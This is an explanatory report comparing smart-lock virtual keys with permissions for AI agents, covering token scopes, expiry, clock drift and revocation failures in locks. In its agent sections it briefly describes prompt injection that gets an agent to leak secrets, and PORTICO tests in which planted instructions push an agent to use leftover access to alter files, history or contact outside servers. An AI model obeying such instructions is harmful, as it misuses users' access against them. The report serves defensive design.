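# Virtual keys as a model for expiring AI agent permissions, and where revocation fails

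## Virtual keys and agent permissions compared

A smart lock is a door lock with a small computer and a radio inside. It opens for a valid digital credential, and some also accept a metal key. A virtual key is a digital credential that the lock's owner sends to another person's phone or account. The owner decides what the key can do and, in some products, what hours it works. The owner can also withdraw the key without meeting the person who has it.

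AI agents need much the same kind of permissions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as reading a calendar, comparing flights or paying for a ticket. The user wants the agent to have enough access for the task, only while the task lasts, and wants to be able to stop it partway through. A virtual key is a familiar model for this arrangement. How well it fits depends mostly on whether the device or server that checks the permission is notified of a withdrawal, and whether the withdrawal also takes effect for copies of the credential and any other programs the agent has brought in.

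### How a virtual key works

A virtual key involves the owner's app, the lock maker's server, the recipient's phone and the lock itself. In the system described by Schlage (2019), an American lock brand, the owner opens the Schlage Home app, chooses a lock and sends a key through the company's servers. The owner can do this from anywhere, even if the lock has no remote connection. The recipient gets a link by text message or email, opens it in the same app and accepts the key. At the door, the phone and the lock connect over Bluetooth. The lock checks the credential on the phone, and the recipient taps the app to unlock.

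The sender of a virtual key enters a name, normally the recipient's, and picks one of two access levels, according to the *Schlage Home App* guide from Allegion, which owns Schlage. Schlage says a Guest key can only lock and unlock the door within Bluetooth range. An Admin key can also work the lock remotely, change its settings, show its activity history, update its software, and add or delete keypad codes. Neither can delete the lock from the owner's account. An Admin can let other people in by creating codes for them, and can also shut people out, since the owner or any Admin may delete a virtual key at any time, according to Allegion's *How to Delete a Virtual Key*.

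According to Allegion's *How to use a Virtual Key*, the link in a Schlage invitation expires after 24 hours or on activation, whichever comes first. None of the steps for creating a key sets an end date for the key itself, so someone has to delete it. Schlage attaches schedules to keypad codes instead, as Allegion's *How to Schedule Codes in the Schlage Home App* explains, so an owner who wants to admit a dog walker only on certain afternoons would send a code.

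Other makers do let owners limit when a phone key works. Yale's *How to Invite Guests to Your Smart Lock* describes how an owner can give a guest permanent, recurring or temporary access through the app. August's *What are the Different Types of Guest Access* lists the same three options, and its example of recurring access is a guest who comes every Tuesday for a short period.

### How an agent calls tools, and why it needs credentials

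A language model on its own only produces text. It acts on the world through tools, which are functions that other programs provide, such as "get the weather", "search hotels" or "add an item to the basket". The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in their July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

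The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out how a tool call works. The client, the program that connects the model to outside systems, asks a server for a list of the tools it offers. Each entry has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server does the work and returns a result. The model reads the result and decides what to do next. A person may see none of this, because *Tools* recommends but does not require that someone always be able to refuse a call.

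An agent needs no permission to read a weather report, but it does to use a private calendar or a payment account. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes two problems with the simplest way to grant that permission, which is to give the agent the user's password. A user who has given several programs the same password cannot shut out one without changing the password and shutting out all of them. A break-in at any one program also exposes everything the password protects. A door code shared by the cleaner, the neighbor and the plumber has the same problems.

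OAuth, the family of standards behind MCP's authorization rules, avoids this by giving each program a separate access token. The token is a piece of data that represents the scope, duration and other attributes of what the user granted (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an authorization server asks the user for consent if necessary and issues the token. The client then sends the token with every request, and the tool's server checks it each time. A scope is a short name such as "files:read" or "files:write". If a token lacks the scope for an action, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then request it. The server must also refuse an expired token. Authorization is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only where a developer has switched it on.

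Scopes matter more for an agent than for ordinary software, because nobody knows in advance exactly which actions the agent will choose. The user states a goal and the agent works out a route to it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different routes can touch different data and services. Permission for one route need not cover another. They also separate the tools an agent can reach from the actions it may take. An agent may have access to a payment tool even though the user has not agreed to a payment. An expiry date limits how long the grant lasts, so a token forgotten after the task ends will stop working on its own.

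### Shared terms

These terms apply to both virtual keys and agent permissions. A credential is data that someone presents to prove they may do something. The issuer grants a permission and may withdraw it. The holder is the person or agent that has and uses the credential, and the verifier checks it and allows or refuses the action. A permission's scope is the actions and resources it covers. A permission expires at a time or event that the issuer set when granting it, and the issuer revokes it by withdrawing it before then. A holder delegates by granting some or all of its permission to another party.

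| Term | Smart lock | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The owner, through the app and the maker's server | The user, through an authorization server |
| Credential | The virtual key | The access token |
| Holder | The recipient, with a phone | The agent, with the client program that stores its token |
| Verifier | The lock, in some products together with the maker's server | The tool's server |
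| Resource | The house behind the door | A calendar, a set of files, a payment account |
| Scope | Guest or Admin access | Named permissions such as "files:read", or a spending limit |
| Expiry | The end of the schedule | The end time of the token |
| Revocation | The owner or an Admin deletes the key | The user or the service cancels the token |
| Delegation | An Admin makes a keypad code for someone else; a Guest cannot | The agent gives a sub-agent part of the task and the access it needs |

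Virtual keys and agent permissions differ most in who or what holds them. A cleaner with a virtual key is a person, so an owner who has second thoughts can call and ask the cleaner to leave. An agent's token is stored in a client program, and the model that decides how to use the token may run elsewhere.

In this report, the virtual key used as a model for agent permissions is the kind that opens a door. The term is also used in AI products. In LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, it means a key that a gateway, a server between applications and AI models, issues for access to models and tools. This key resembles the door key in that it can carry a time limit, and it can also carry a budget. In Portkey's *Virtual Keys*, the term means an identifier that stands in for a model provider's real key, which is kept in a vault. According to Portkey's *Create Virtual Key*, Portkey has deprecated the feature,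 but existing keys still work.

### A cleaner and a travel agent

Suppose a homeowner gives a cleaner a virtual key for Tuesday from 9:00 to 12:00. The homeowner is the issuer, the cleaner is the holder and the lock is the verifier. The scope is locking and unlocking one door. The permission expires at noon, and the homeowner can revoke it at 10:00 if something goes wrong.

On the same day, the homeowner asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip. The agent may read the homeowner's calendar and spend up to $800 until 17:00. To save time, it starts a sub-agent, a second program, just to search for hotels. The sub-agent needs the travel dates and a price ceiling, but not the rest of the calendar or the power to pay. How the travel agent passes on its permission determines whether the sub-agent receives only what it needs.

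Payment companies already sell something close to the $800 grant. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates a "shared payment token" that names one seller, a maximum amount and a time limit. The seller can charge the buyer's card within those limits without seeing the card number. The agent can revoke the token at any time, after which the seller cannot create a payment with it. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lasts exactly 24 hours. A token ends when it expires, the issuer revokes it, the seller marks it as resolved, or purchases use up the allowed amount. The cleaner's key has no equivalent of the spending limit, because opening the door twenty times before noon does not use up the key, whereas each purchase leaves the travel agent with less to spend.

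In the Stripe arrangement, the travel agent also changes roles, since it is a holder to the homeowner and an issuer to the hotel. The example gives the agent slightly more freedom than Stripe's own consumer wallet did when the company published *Giving agents the ability to pay*. At that time, the buyer had to approve each spending request before the agent received a card or token, and Stripe was still planning to offer spending limits that the buyer sets once.

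### What a single guest key leaves out

A Guest key offers a fairly limited form of sharing. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, measures online systems against the way people share things offline. It is a pre-draft document from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops technical specifications for digital identity, and it lists seven features taken from Marc Stiegler. Sharing should be dynamic (done without undue delay), attenuated (the giver can pass on part of a permission), chained (the recipient can pass it on again), composable (someone can use permissions from different sources in one request), revocable, and accountable (each grant has a responsible party). It should also work across organizations that neither trust each other nor share information.

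The cleaner's key does well on the first of these and on revocation. The homeowner can send it from another city and later delete it without affecting anyone else's key. It also provides some accountability, because each recipient signs in with a separate account. Bucci and colleagues use the word "delegation" only for sharing like this, where the giver can withdraw one person's access alone and trace its use to that person. They call it impersonation when a club member shares their own secret entry code with a friend. The club cannot tell the two apart, and the member cannot shut the friend out without getting a new code.

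A Guest key does not support chaining. If the cleaner is ill on Tuesday and wants to send a colleague, the colleague needs either a new key from the homeowner or the cleaner's phone. Bucci and colleagues consider it a design mistake to ban passing a permission along, because people get around the ban by lending the credential itself, which exposes more than the one permission and leaves a record that names the wrong person. The homeowner could avoid the problem by giving the cleaner an Admin key, but that would also give the cleaner control of the settings and the activity history, which the job doesn't require.

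Schlage also limits attenuation by offering only two access levels. An owner cannot send a key that shows the activity history without allowing changes to the settings, and a Guest cannot pass on part of a Guest key. A system that let each holder pass on narrower permissions, but never wider ones, would suit the travel agent better, since the hotel search needs only a small part of the travel agent's access.

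Virtual keys for front doors make little use of the remaining two features, combining permissions and crossing organizations. One owner's key is enough to open a door, so there is nothing to combine, but an agent booking a business trip could easily need the traveler's permission to read the calendar and the employer's permission to charge a company account. Virtual keys also work only with their own maker's locks and accounts. The recipient of a Schlage key must first open a Schlage account, and a cleaner whose clients have Schlage and Yale locks will have two apps and two accounts.

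### Digital keys in 2026

The lock industry has begun to deal with that last problem. On February 26, 2026, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, a trade group for makers of connected devices, released Aliro 1.0, a common protocol and credential format for phones, watches and locks. The alliance's *Introducing Aliro 1.0* (2026) reports that Apple, Google and Samsung have committed their phone wallets to it. Aliro uses asymmetric cryptography, so a device can prove it has a secret key without sending that key to the lock. It also works without network coverage, such as in an underground garage, although an offline lock cannot receive a revocation. By April, certified locks that work with Samsung's wallet were on sale from brands including Aqara, Nuki, ULTRALOQ and Schlage, according to Samsung's *Your Galaxy Is Your New Front Door Key* (2026).

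Nelson Henry, the chair of Aliro's steering committee, explained in SecurityInfoWatch's *After Aliro 1.0's Release, Its Steering Committee Chair Addresses Practical Questions* (2026) that the standard covers the link between the personal device and the reader on the door, and leaves the systems behind the reader as they are. In the terms above, it standardizes how a holder proves something to a verifier. The Alliance has listed secure key sharing, which would correspond to delegation, for a future phase, so the first version does not offer an industry-wide model for passing permissions on.

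### Where an agent differs from a cleaner

An agent acts much faster than a cleaner. If the homeowner deletes the cleaner's key ten minutes into the visit, the cleaner has probably used it once. An agent can send many requests in the time it takes someone to notice an odd charge, find the right app and press "revoke". Bucci and colleagues note that agents sometimes exist for only seconds, and argue that safeguards designed around human mistakes and speed cannot keep up. A few minutes' delay in revoking access may be tolerable for a front door but costly for a payment account.

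Credentials for agents are also easy to copy. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Aliro's secret key never has to reach the lock, but a bearer token travels to the tool's server with every MCP request. If someone copies it along the way, nobody notices, because the original is still there. A cleverly written message may also get an agent's language model to disclose a secret it holds, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever build an agent that is immune to this. A credential that requires the agent to prove it holds a secret key is harder to steal in transit, but the agent must then protect that key.

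Agents routinely delegate work, which a cleaner rarely does. A homeowner would be surprised to learn that three strangers had done the cleaning, but an agent that splits a job among several others is working as its developers intended. In the workflows that Zhou and Zhang describe, an orchestrating agent gathers information, revises its plan and delegates parts of the task to other agents, each of which can have its own identity and credentials. The user who approved the travel agent may not know that the hotel sub-agent exists, let alone what access it received.

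Finally, only one lock checks the cleaner's key, while a single agent task can involve many verifiers. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes a typical Model Context Protocol (MCP) deployment as more than a two-party exchange between a user and an application. Under MCP's rules, a server may accept only tokens that an authorization server issued for that particular server, so the calendar, the airline and the hotel would each need a different one. This prevents a token leaked from the hotel from being used at the airline, but it also means that no single server has information about the whole task. If the travel agent books a $500 flight while its sub-agent, with payment access it should never have had, books a $400 hotel, each seller has reason to accept a purchase below the $800 limit, even though the homeowner spends $900 in total. Zhou and Zhang give a similar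 case, in which two purchasing agents each stay within their own limit of one item but together buy two for a user who wanted one. Their remedy is a shared record in which an agent must reserve part of the limit before it buys anything.

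## When a permission ends and who checks the clock

The homeowner's cleaner may enter from 9:00 to 12:00 on Tuesday, and the travel agent may spend money until 17:00. To enforce limits like these, a verifier needs an exact rule for the moments at the edges. The JSON Web Token, a common format for access tokens, has one. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define a "not before" field (nbf) and an "expiration time" field (exp), each a count of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the verifier's clock reads *t*, it may accept the token only when

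nbf ≤ *t* < exp

A permission is valid from its start time up to, but not including, its end time. A token that expires at 17:00:00 still works at 16:59:59 and fails at 17:00:00.

A recurring window adds conditions on the day and the hour. According to Master Lock's *Access Profiles and Permissions*, the digital key for the company's Bluetooth locks can have a start date, an end date, a list of weekdays and daily opening hours. The key works only when the current time satisfies all of them. The sample key is valid from 17:02 on Friday, May 5, 2023 to 17:02 the following Wednesday, but only on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00. If all those times are in UTC, the key opens the lock only on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, because Friday's hours end two minutes before the key becomes active.

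The end date is optional in both formats. A Master Lock key without one stays valid indefinitely, so an issuer who forgets to set one grants permanent access.

Expiry needs no message from the issuer because the end time is already in the credential, and the verifier compares it with the clock. The cleaner's key will stop working at noon even if the homeowner's phone is off and the maker's server is down. Withdrawing the key at 10:00 is harder because someone has to get new information to the lock. But expiry works only if the verifier itself makes the comparison, has roughly the right time, and can detect a changed end time. A digital signature on the token meets the last requirement, but locks have had trouble with the first two.

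### Locks that did not enforce the end time

Sciener makes hardware and software for locks that many brands sell, and owners manage the locks through its TTLock app. In *Say Friend and Enter*, Aronsky, Strovinsky and Telem (2024) found that only the app, not the lock, enforced every limit on a virtual key, including its validity period. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported in *Sceiner firmware locks and associated devices are vulnerable to encryption downgrade* (2024) that someone who obtained a key could therefore use it after it was meant to expire. The center listed no software fix.

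A student's test found a similar weakness in the Glue lock. Viderberg (2019), in *Vulnerability Report Glue Smart Lock State Consistency Attack*, created a guest account with a time limit and let the limit pass. The guest could still open the door over Bluetooth when the lock had no hub (the separate device that links it to the network), but got an error message when it had one. The lock evidently did not check the end time itself, and the refusal depended on other parts of the system being connected. This was one test of one product, but any lock that leaves the check to an app or a server has the same weakness.

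In *No Key, No Problem* (2025), the most detailed of these studies, Diao, Dang and colleagues reverse-engineered the Android app that controls the Master Lock D1000, a deadbolt, and analyzed the messages between phone and lock. They found that guests could keep unlocking the door after their access should have expired. A malicious user could extend temporary access indefinitely and lock other users out. Attackers could also forge entries in the lock's activity history and keep real ones from reaching the company's servers, so an owner could not rely on the log to spot overstaying guests.

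### Locks with the wrong time

If a lock's clock runs behind, an expired key can keep working, and if it runs far ahead, a current key can be rejected. Many locks cannot set their own clocks. According to Master Lock's *Time Management*, the company's connected locks have no Wi-Fi and cannot get the time from the internet, so a user's phone checks and corrects the lock's clock whenever it connects over Bluetooth. The phone can do this only if its key includes permission to write the time, which Master Lock asks developers to include in every key. A guest's phone may therefore set the clock that determines when the guest's own access ends.

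Developers can restrict how a phone updates the lock's clock. Master Lock's *TimeManagementStrategy* has settings to always accept the phone's time, check it against a trusted online source first, or never change the lock's clock. A compromise setting checks the time only if the phone is online and allows a difference of up to four minutes. The strictest check protects against someone changing the phone's time, but it can block a valid correction at a lock with no reception. For such locks, Master Lock suggests leaving that check off for trusted users.

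When a lock's battery dies, its clock stops, and when the power returns the clock continues from where it left off. Suppose a cleaner's key is valid from 9:00 to 12:00 on Tuesday, but the battery dies at 8:00 and the homeowner replaces it at 11:00. The clock now reads 8:00, so the key does not work yet. If nobody corrects the clock, the key will work from 12:00 to 15:00. The cleaner's phone cannot correct it at 11:00, because the lock only accepts a connection from a key that is valid by the lock's clock. Master Lock advises setting an earlier start date, for instance the last time a phone was in contact with the lock. That gets the cleaner in, but it may also let the key work before its intended start.

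LOQED's *A key with a time schedule or limited validity does not work* explains that the company's locks keep the time when their internet connection fails, but can lose track of it if they restart before reconnecting. Keys with a schedule or an end date may then stop working until the connection returns. This is safer for the owner than what happened with the Glue lock, but much worse for a guest who arrives at midnight with a valid key.

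A key with no end date can still fail if the lock's clock is wrong. Unloc's *Incorrect System Clock on Salto Lock* describes an app that fetches short-lived key data each time, to reduce the risk of abuse. A Salto lock with the wrong time may reject that data. If the clock is only slightly off, the same key may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Someone then has to visit the lock with a special programming device.

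*Ensuring Accurate Timekeeping in McGrath Smart Locks for Reliable Scheduled Functions*, from the lock supplier LSC, explains that McGrath locks store the time in UTC along with the difference from local time, but cannot detect when daylight saving time starts or ends. A user has to confirm the change in the app, or a gateway has to send the lock the new difference. Until then, a code for 10:00 to 12:00 may work or fail at the wrong hour. A one-time window can avoid the problem if the lock stores its start and end in UTC, but a recurring window such as "every Tuesday at 9:00" always depends on local time.

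Sometimes the issuer doesn't want access to end exactly on time. When a host connects a smart lock to Airbnb, each guest's door code expires 30 minutes after checkout by default, according to Airbnb's *Set up and manage your listing’s connected smart lock*. The host can choose anything from 15 minutes to 2 hours. The extra time keeps late guests from being locked out, and Airbnb doesn't show it to guests, presumably because they would treat it as part of the stay. Airbnb also recommends a backup way in, such as a lockbox with a key. A metal key works whatever time the lock's clock shows, but it never expires, so Airbnb tells the host when a guest receives the backup instructions so that the host can change them.

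### Choosing an end time for an agent's token

Clocks are less of a problem for agent tokens. The tool's server is normally online, so it can keep its own clock accurate and doesn't need to ask the agent for the time. Servers' clocks can still differ slightly. If the airline's clock is two minutes slow and the hotel's is one minute fast, a travel agent's access that expires at 17:00 will end at 17:02 at the airline and at 16:59 at the hotel. Jones and colleagues let verifiers allow for this by adding some leeway, "usually no more than a few minutes", at either end of the window.

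A verifier may also reject a new token because its clock is behind the issuer's, which makes the token appear to come from the future. The issue report *the iat claim and clock skew issues* describes this problem in OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. The standard allows leeway for the expiry time but does not specify whether to accept a token with a future issue time, so one verifier may accept it and another may reject it.

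Even this leeway can matter at an agent's speed, because five extra minutes at five requests a second allow 1,500 more requests. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin that generalizes this. If a verifier relies on a token's time limit to end access, the number of unauthorized operations grows in proportion to *v* × TTL, where *v* is the agent's speed and TTL (time to live) is how long the token lasts. A limit on the number of actions would not depend on the agent's speed.

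The choice of end time is therefore a compromise. A long window gives a thief more time to use a stolen token. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking token that someone intercepts and uses days later to change a flight. It finds that none of the three agent communication protocols it covers enforces token expiry. A short window may close before the work is finished. With a ten-minute token, the travel agent could book the flight but lose access before booking the hotel. The homeowner could renew the permission every ten minutes, but would probably soon start approving requests without reading them.

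One way to reduce the damage an attacker can do by taking over an agent is to put a time limit in every permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a permission as *k* = (ρ, ω, γ, τ), where ρ is the resource, ω the operation, γ the conditions an action must meet, and τ the time limit. An agent that passes the permission on can shorten τ but cannot lengthen it. An attacker who takes over an agent at time *t* can use only the permissions that have not yet expired, and each of them only until it expires. A controller can support longer work by renewing short permissions and recording each renewal.

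The verifier also has to check the time at the right moment. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* compares checking at the start of a job, at each data retrieval, and before the agent returns its results. With only the first check, a travel agent that begins at 16:50 could still be making payments at 17:20. The paper favors a check at each retrieval. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, likewise argue for a decision at every tool call rather than broad trust at the start. MCP's rule that the client must send its token with every request fits this approach. Even so, if a server accepts a request at 16:59 and takes ten minutes to carry it out, the work will continue past the deadline.

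### Ending access when the subtask ends

An end time of 17:00 is a guess about when the travel agent will finish. If it finishes at 14:00, it keeps access it no longer needs for three hours. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent should get access to sensitive systems only when it needs it and only until the immediate task ends.

A system called PORTICO applies this idea to coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase to mean temporary access that remains after the reason for it has gone. PORTICO sits between the agent's language model and its tools, and follows a written task contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may ask for later, which events end that extra access, and what it may never touch.

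In the paper's main example, the agent has to give a program an optional timeout, which limits how long an operation may take. The agent starts in api.py and has to carry the change through to a second file, serialization.py, which it needs for only part of the job.

| Step | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Gives access to api.py, its test file and the test command |
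| 2 | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| 3 | Asks for access to serialization.py | Grants it, and issues handles for reading and writing |
| 4 | Reads and edits serialization.py | Allows both actions |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Ends the grant and removes the handles |
| 6 | Tries to use an old handle | Refuses |

A handle is a reference to one permission, such as writing to serialization.py. The agent receives only the handle, while PORTICO keeps the record of what the handle allows. Each handle belongs to one task and one epoch, the period when a particular grant is open. When the tests pass, the epoch ends and all its handles stop working, whether the work took ten seconds or an hour. The agent may still have the file's name in its conversation, but the name doesn't give it access. To edit the file again, the agent needs a new grant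 with new handles.

The agent cannot decide when an epoch ends. PORTICO accepts a test result only if it ran the test itself. It also accepts a phase change from the software that runs the workflow, or a decision from a person who has signed in. The language model cannot close a grant by writing that the subtask is complete, or reopen one by writing that it needs more time. This avoids the weakness of a lock that gets the time from a guest's phone, which lets the guest control when their own access ends.

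Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO against a comparison system that granted the same permissions at the same points but never ended them. In ten runs, the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask had closed. PORTICO refused all ten times, and the comparison system always allowed it. Both systems completed the task every time. In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to use its old access to change files, alter the project's version history or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six, and the comparison system blocked none.

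The clean split largely results from the test design, since the comparison system had no way to refuse. The tests show that PORTICO ends access when it should, but they do not measure how often agents misuse access they no longer need, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim they do. In 14 tasks on real software projects, none of the six setups tested, including one with full access, did anything the contract prohibited. Leftover access seems dangerous mainly when something, such as a planted instruction, leads the agent to use it.

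PORTICO also hides expired handles from the list of actions the model can choose. In principle, this should save the agent from wasting time on requests that will fail. In one set of tests, there were 67 blocked requests under PORTICO, compared with 84 when the model could still see a broad list of actions. But in another set, there were 48 under PORTICO and 39 with the broad list.

Ending access when a set event occurs can still end it too soon. In additional tests on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while a system that never revoked access completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant before the agent had finished with it or offered no approved way to get it back, and some models did not ask for a new grant when they needed one. Santos-Grueiro considers this kind of failure preferable because the owner can see an unfinished task but may never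 notice leftover access. In a small test with newer models, revocation did not change how many of the three tasks each model completed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one, but three tasks are too few to settle whether revocation lowers completion rates for these models.

PORTICO's guarantees depend on every action going through PORTICO, and on PORTICO correctly identifying the files and effects involved. If the agent can reach a file by another route, removing the handle doesn't stop it, just as a time limit in the TTLock app didn't stop anyone who could reach the lock without the app. The tests also handled only one request at a time. A system that runs several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each action, because otherwise a request that PORTICO approved just before the grant ended could take effect afterwards.

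The other assumption is that the contract is sound. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately listed the wrong file as an allowed extra in the example contract, PORTICO granted access to it, and the agent committed the violation that the contract should have prevented. When the contract left out the extra file the agent needed, the agent could not finish the work. Someone has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes or whether two people would write the same one.

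A contract for the travel agent would need to end the permission on an event that the agent cannot fake, such as a booking confirmation sent directly by the airline. But if every flight is full, no confirmation arrives, and a permission that ends only on confirmation stays open. PORTICO deals with this partly by also ending grants when a phase of the work or the whole run is over. A time limit is a simpler backstop, and some widely used services already combine one with an ending event.

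GitHub, where developers store code and run automated jobs, creates a token for each job. The token expires when the job finishes or after a maximum lifetime, whichever comes first. On GitHub's own machines, a job can run for at most six hours, so the token can last no longer than that. On a customer's machines, a job can run for five days, but the token lasts for at most 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub tells developers to use a personal access token or some other method. A personal access token does not expire when the job finishes, so a limit meant to keep access short can lead developers to use a credential that outlasts the job.

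## Revoking a key when the lock is offline

When the homeowner deletes the cleaner's key at 10:00, the app changes a record on the lock maker's server. Many locks keep their own record of who may enter, and go on using it until a message changes it. A revocation needs this message because, unlike an end time, it cannot be written into the key in advance. The revocation delay is the time between when the issuer withdraws the key and when the verifier starts refusing it. A lock with its own internet connection may get the message in seconds. A lock that has only Bluetooth gets it only when someone brings a phone to the door and the phone passes it on.

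### When the guest's own phone carries the message

*Smart Locks* (Ho, Leung and colleagues, 2016) examined five home locks then on sale: August, Danalock, Kevo, Okidokeys and Lockitron. Only Lockitron had its own internet connection. The other four relied on users' phones to relay data between the lock and the maker's server.

Relaying a revocation through a user's phone works only if that user cooperates. In the Danalock, the main example in Ho and colleagues' study, the server sent the revocation to the phone of the person losing access. If that phone was offline, the message never reached the lock, and the key kept opening the door. Ho and colleagues point out that revoking a key amounts to marking a phone as untrusted, so the system should not trust that phone to deliver the message.

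The study considered two people who might benefit: a thief with the owner's phone, and someone whose legitimate access the owner has withdrawn, such as a former tenant or babysitter.

| Lock | How it received updates | Who could keep access after a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| August | Users' phones | A thief |
| Danalock | Users' phones | A thief or a former guest |
| Kevo | Users' phones | A thief or a former guest |
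| Okidokeys | Users' phones | A thief or a former guest, in some cases only briefly |
| Lockitron | Its own Wi-Fi connection | Neither |

The Danalock server sent a revocation only to the phone of the person losing access, so an offline phone kept its access even if someone else in the household used the lock with a connected phone. The lock also stored no activity history and relied on each phone to report its own use, so visits made with the offline phone never appeared in the history.

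Danalock's app and website both showed the owner that the revocation had succeeded, but only the server's record had changed. The app would have needed confirmation from the lock to show accurately that a guest could no longer get in.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a metal key is no easier to revoke, since the owner has to rekey or replace the lock, and that an ordinary lock keeps no history. But people who hand out metal keys know this, whereas an owner who has seen a virtual key's revocation confirmed and no strange visits in the activity history may reasonably believe that the former guest is locked out and take no other precautions.

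Lockitron avoided the problem by sending every request from the user's app through its server. The server checked the current list of users, then sent the command to the lock over a Wi-Fi connection that stayed open. A deleted key stopped working because the server refused the request before it reached the lock. The lock could also report its own activity, so the record of a visit did not depend on the phone.

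However, people with valid keys might be locked out if the server or the home's internet connection went down. They would then need the metal key, which all five locks still accepted. Wi-Fi also made the lock more expensive and used more power. Lockitron slept when idle to save its battery, and users had to knock on the door to wake it. A direct connection also gives remote attackers a way to reach the lock without first taking over someone's phone.

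### Why an offline lock cannot always be right

The choice between Danalock's approach and Lockitron's is an example of the CAP theorem, a result about computer systems whose parts communicate over a network. Gilbert and Lynch (2012), in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, trace it to Eric Brewer, who in 2000 proposed a basic trade-off between consistency, availability and partition tolerance. For a smart lock, consistency means that the lock and the server have the same current list of users. Availability means that everyone on the list can get in whenever they want. A partition is a break in communication between the parts, and a system tolerates partitions if it still meets its guarantees when they happen. By the theorem, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition.

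Suppose the lock last received an update at 9:00, when the cleaner's key was valid. At 10:05, the cleaner arrives with a phone that has no reception. The homeowner may have deleted the key at 10:00, but the lock has received the same data either way, so it has to respond the same way. It could admit someone whose key was deleted if it opens, or turn away a cleaner who has every right to enter if it stays shut. Better encryption doesn't help, because the lock still has no way to check whether the key was deleted.

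Danalock opened in this situation, and Lockitron stayed shut. Ho and colleagues consider neither choice always correct, since most breaks in communication have innocent causes, such as a mobile network failure or a server outage. (A tool's server faces the same choice about an agent's token if it cannot reach the authorization server, although it is rarely offline for long.) A lock maker can limit how long the lock uses an old list and make it harder for one person to keep the list from changing.

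### Letting any honest user deliver the update

Ho and colleagues propose a repair that requires no new hardware. It is a form of eventual consistency, in which parts of a system may disagree for a while but agree again once messages get through. When the owner installs the lock, the lock and the server agree on a secret key that no phone has. Whenever anyone uses the lock, their app fetches the latest access list from the server and passes it to the lock. The server signs the list and includes a version number or a timestamp. The lock accepts the list only if the signature is genuine and the list is newer than the one it has.

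Suppose version 12 of the list includes the cleaner, and at 10:00 the homeowner deletes the cleaner's key, which creates version 13. The cleaner's phone cannot change version 13 without invalidating the signature, but it can fail to deliver the new list. The lock then keeps using version 12 and opens for the cleaner. At 15:00, the homeowner's daughter comes home, and her phone delivers version 13 as she unlocks the door. The cleaner's key stops working after a revocation delay of five hours, and a saved copy of version 12 cannot restore it because the lock refuses older lists.

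The lock handles its activity history in much the same way. It numbers each event and stores it until the server sends a signed receipt. Even if the cleaner's phone doesn't report an 11:00 visit, the daughter's phone will send the record to the server at 15:00. Okidokeys already had part of this design, but its lock received updates only when an owner asked for a sync. Ho and colleagues wanted every connected user's phone to deliver them automatically.

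They expected the delay to be a few hours in most homes, and a worried owner could go home and use the lock at once. But the design sets no upper limit, so if nobody else visits a holiday cottage for a month, a former guest keeps access for that month. Ho and colleagues recommended a similar rule for locks with their own connection, which would ask the server first but use the last list if the server did not answer. That would spare residents from Lockitron's lockouts, but it would also let an old key work during an outage.

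### Access that survived an update

Six years later, *Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2022) examined eight locks and two trackers for finding lost belongings, all of which used phones as their link to the internet. All ten had flaws that let a temporary user keep access permanently. Four (the Honeywell and Geonfino locks and the Tile and Chipolo trackers) also let that user share the access with other people. The Kwikset Aura lock let a guest gain powers meant only for an owner.

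In the 2016 study, revocation failed because a message did not arrive. Zhou and colleagues found that access could continue even after an honest user's phone had updated the lock. They attribute much of this to the difference between what the server and the lock store. A server may record each user's identity, sign-in method, role, permissions and inviter. A lock has less memory and power, and may store only a secret key and a few details about what the key can do. If converting the server's records for the lock loses the link between a key and a person, the owner can delete the person and leave the key in place.

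Six of the products, Ultraloq, Honeywell, Schlage Sense, Geonfino, Tile and Chipolo, shared access by giving the guest's app a secret key that never changed. The key did not contain the guest's name, permissions or hours. Revoking a guest's access changed the server's record, but a guest who had kept the key could still use it, just as someone who remembers a shared door code can.

The Kwikset Aura enrolled guests more securely, because its server checked each new guest before the lock accepted the guest's phone. The lock then paired with the phone over Bluetooth and discarded the proof from the server. After that, it checked only the pairing, which it stored under a name supplied by the phone. Deleting the guest's account left the pairing in place. An owner could go to the door and delete pairings from a list, but a guest's phone might appear there under the owner's name. The lock also did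 not record who was an owner and who was a guest. Only the app on the guest's own phone limited what the guest could do, by hiding the owner's controls.

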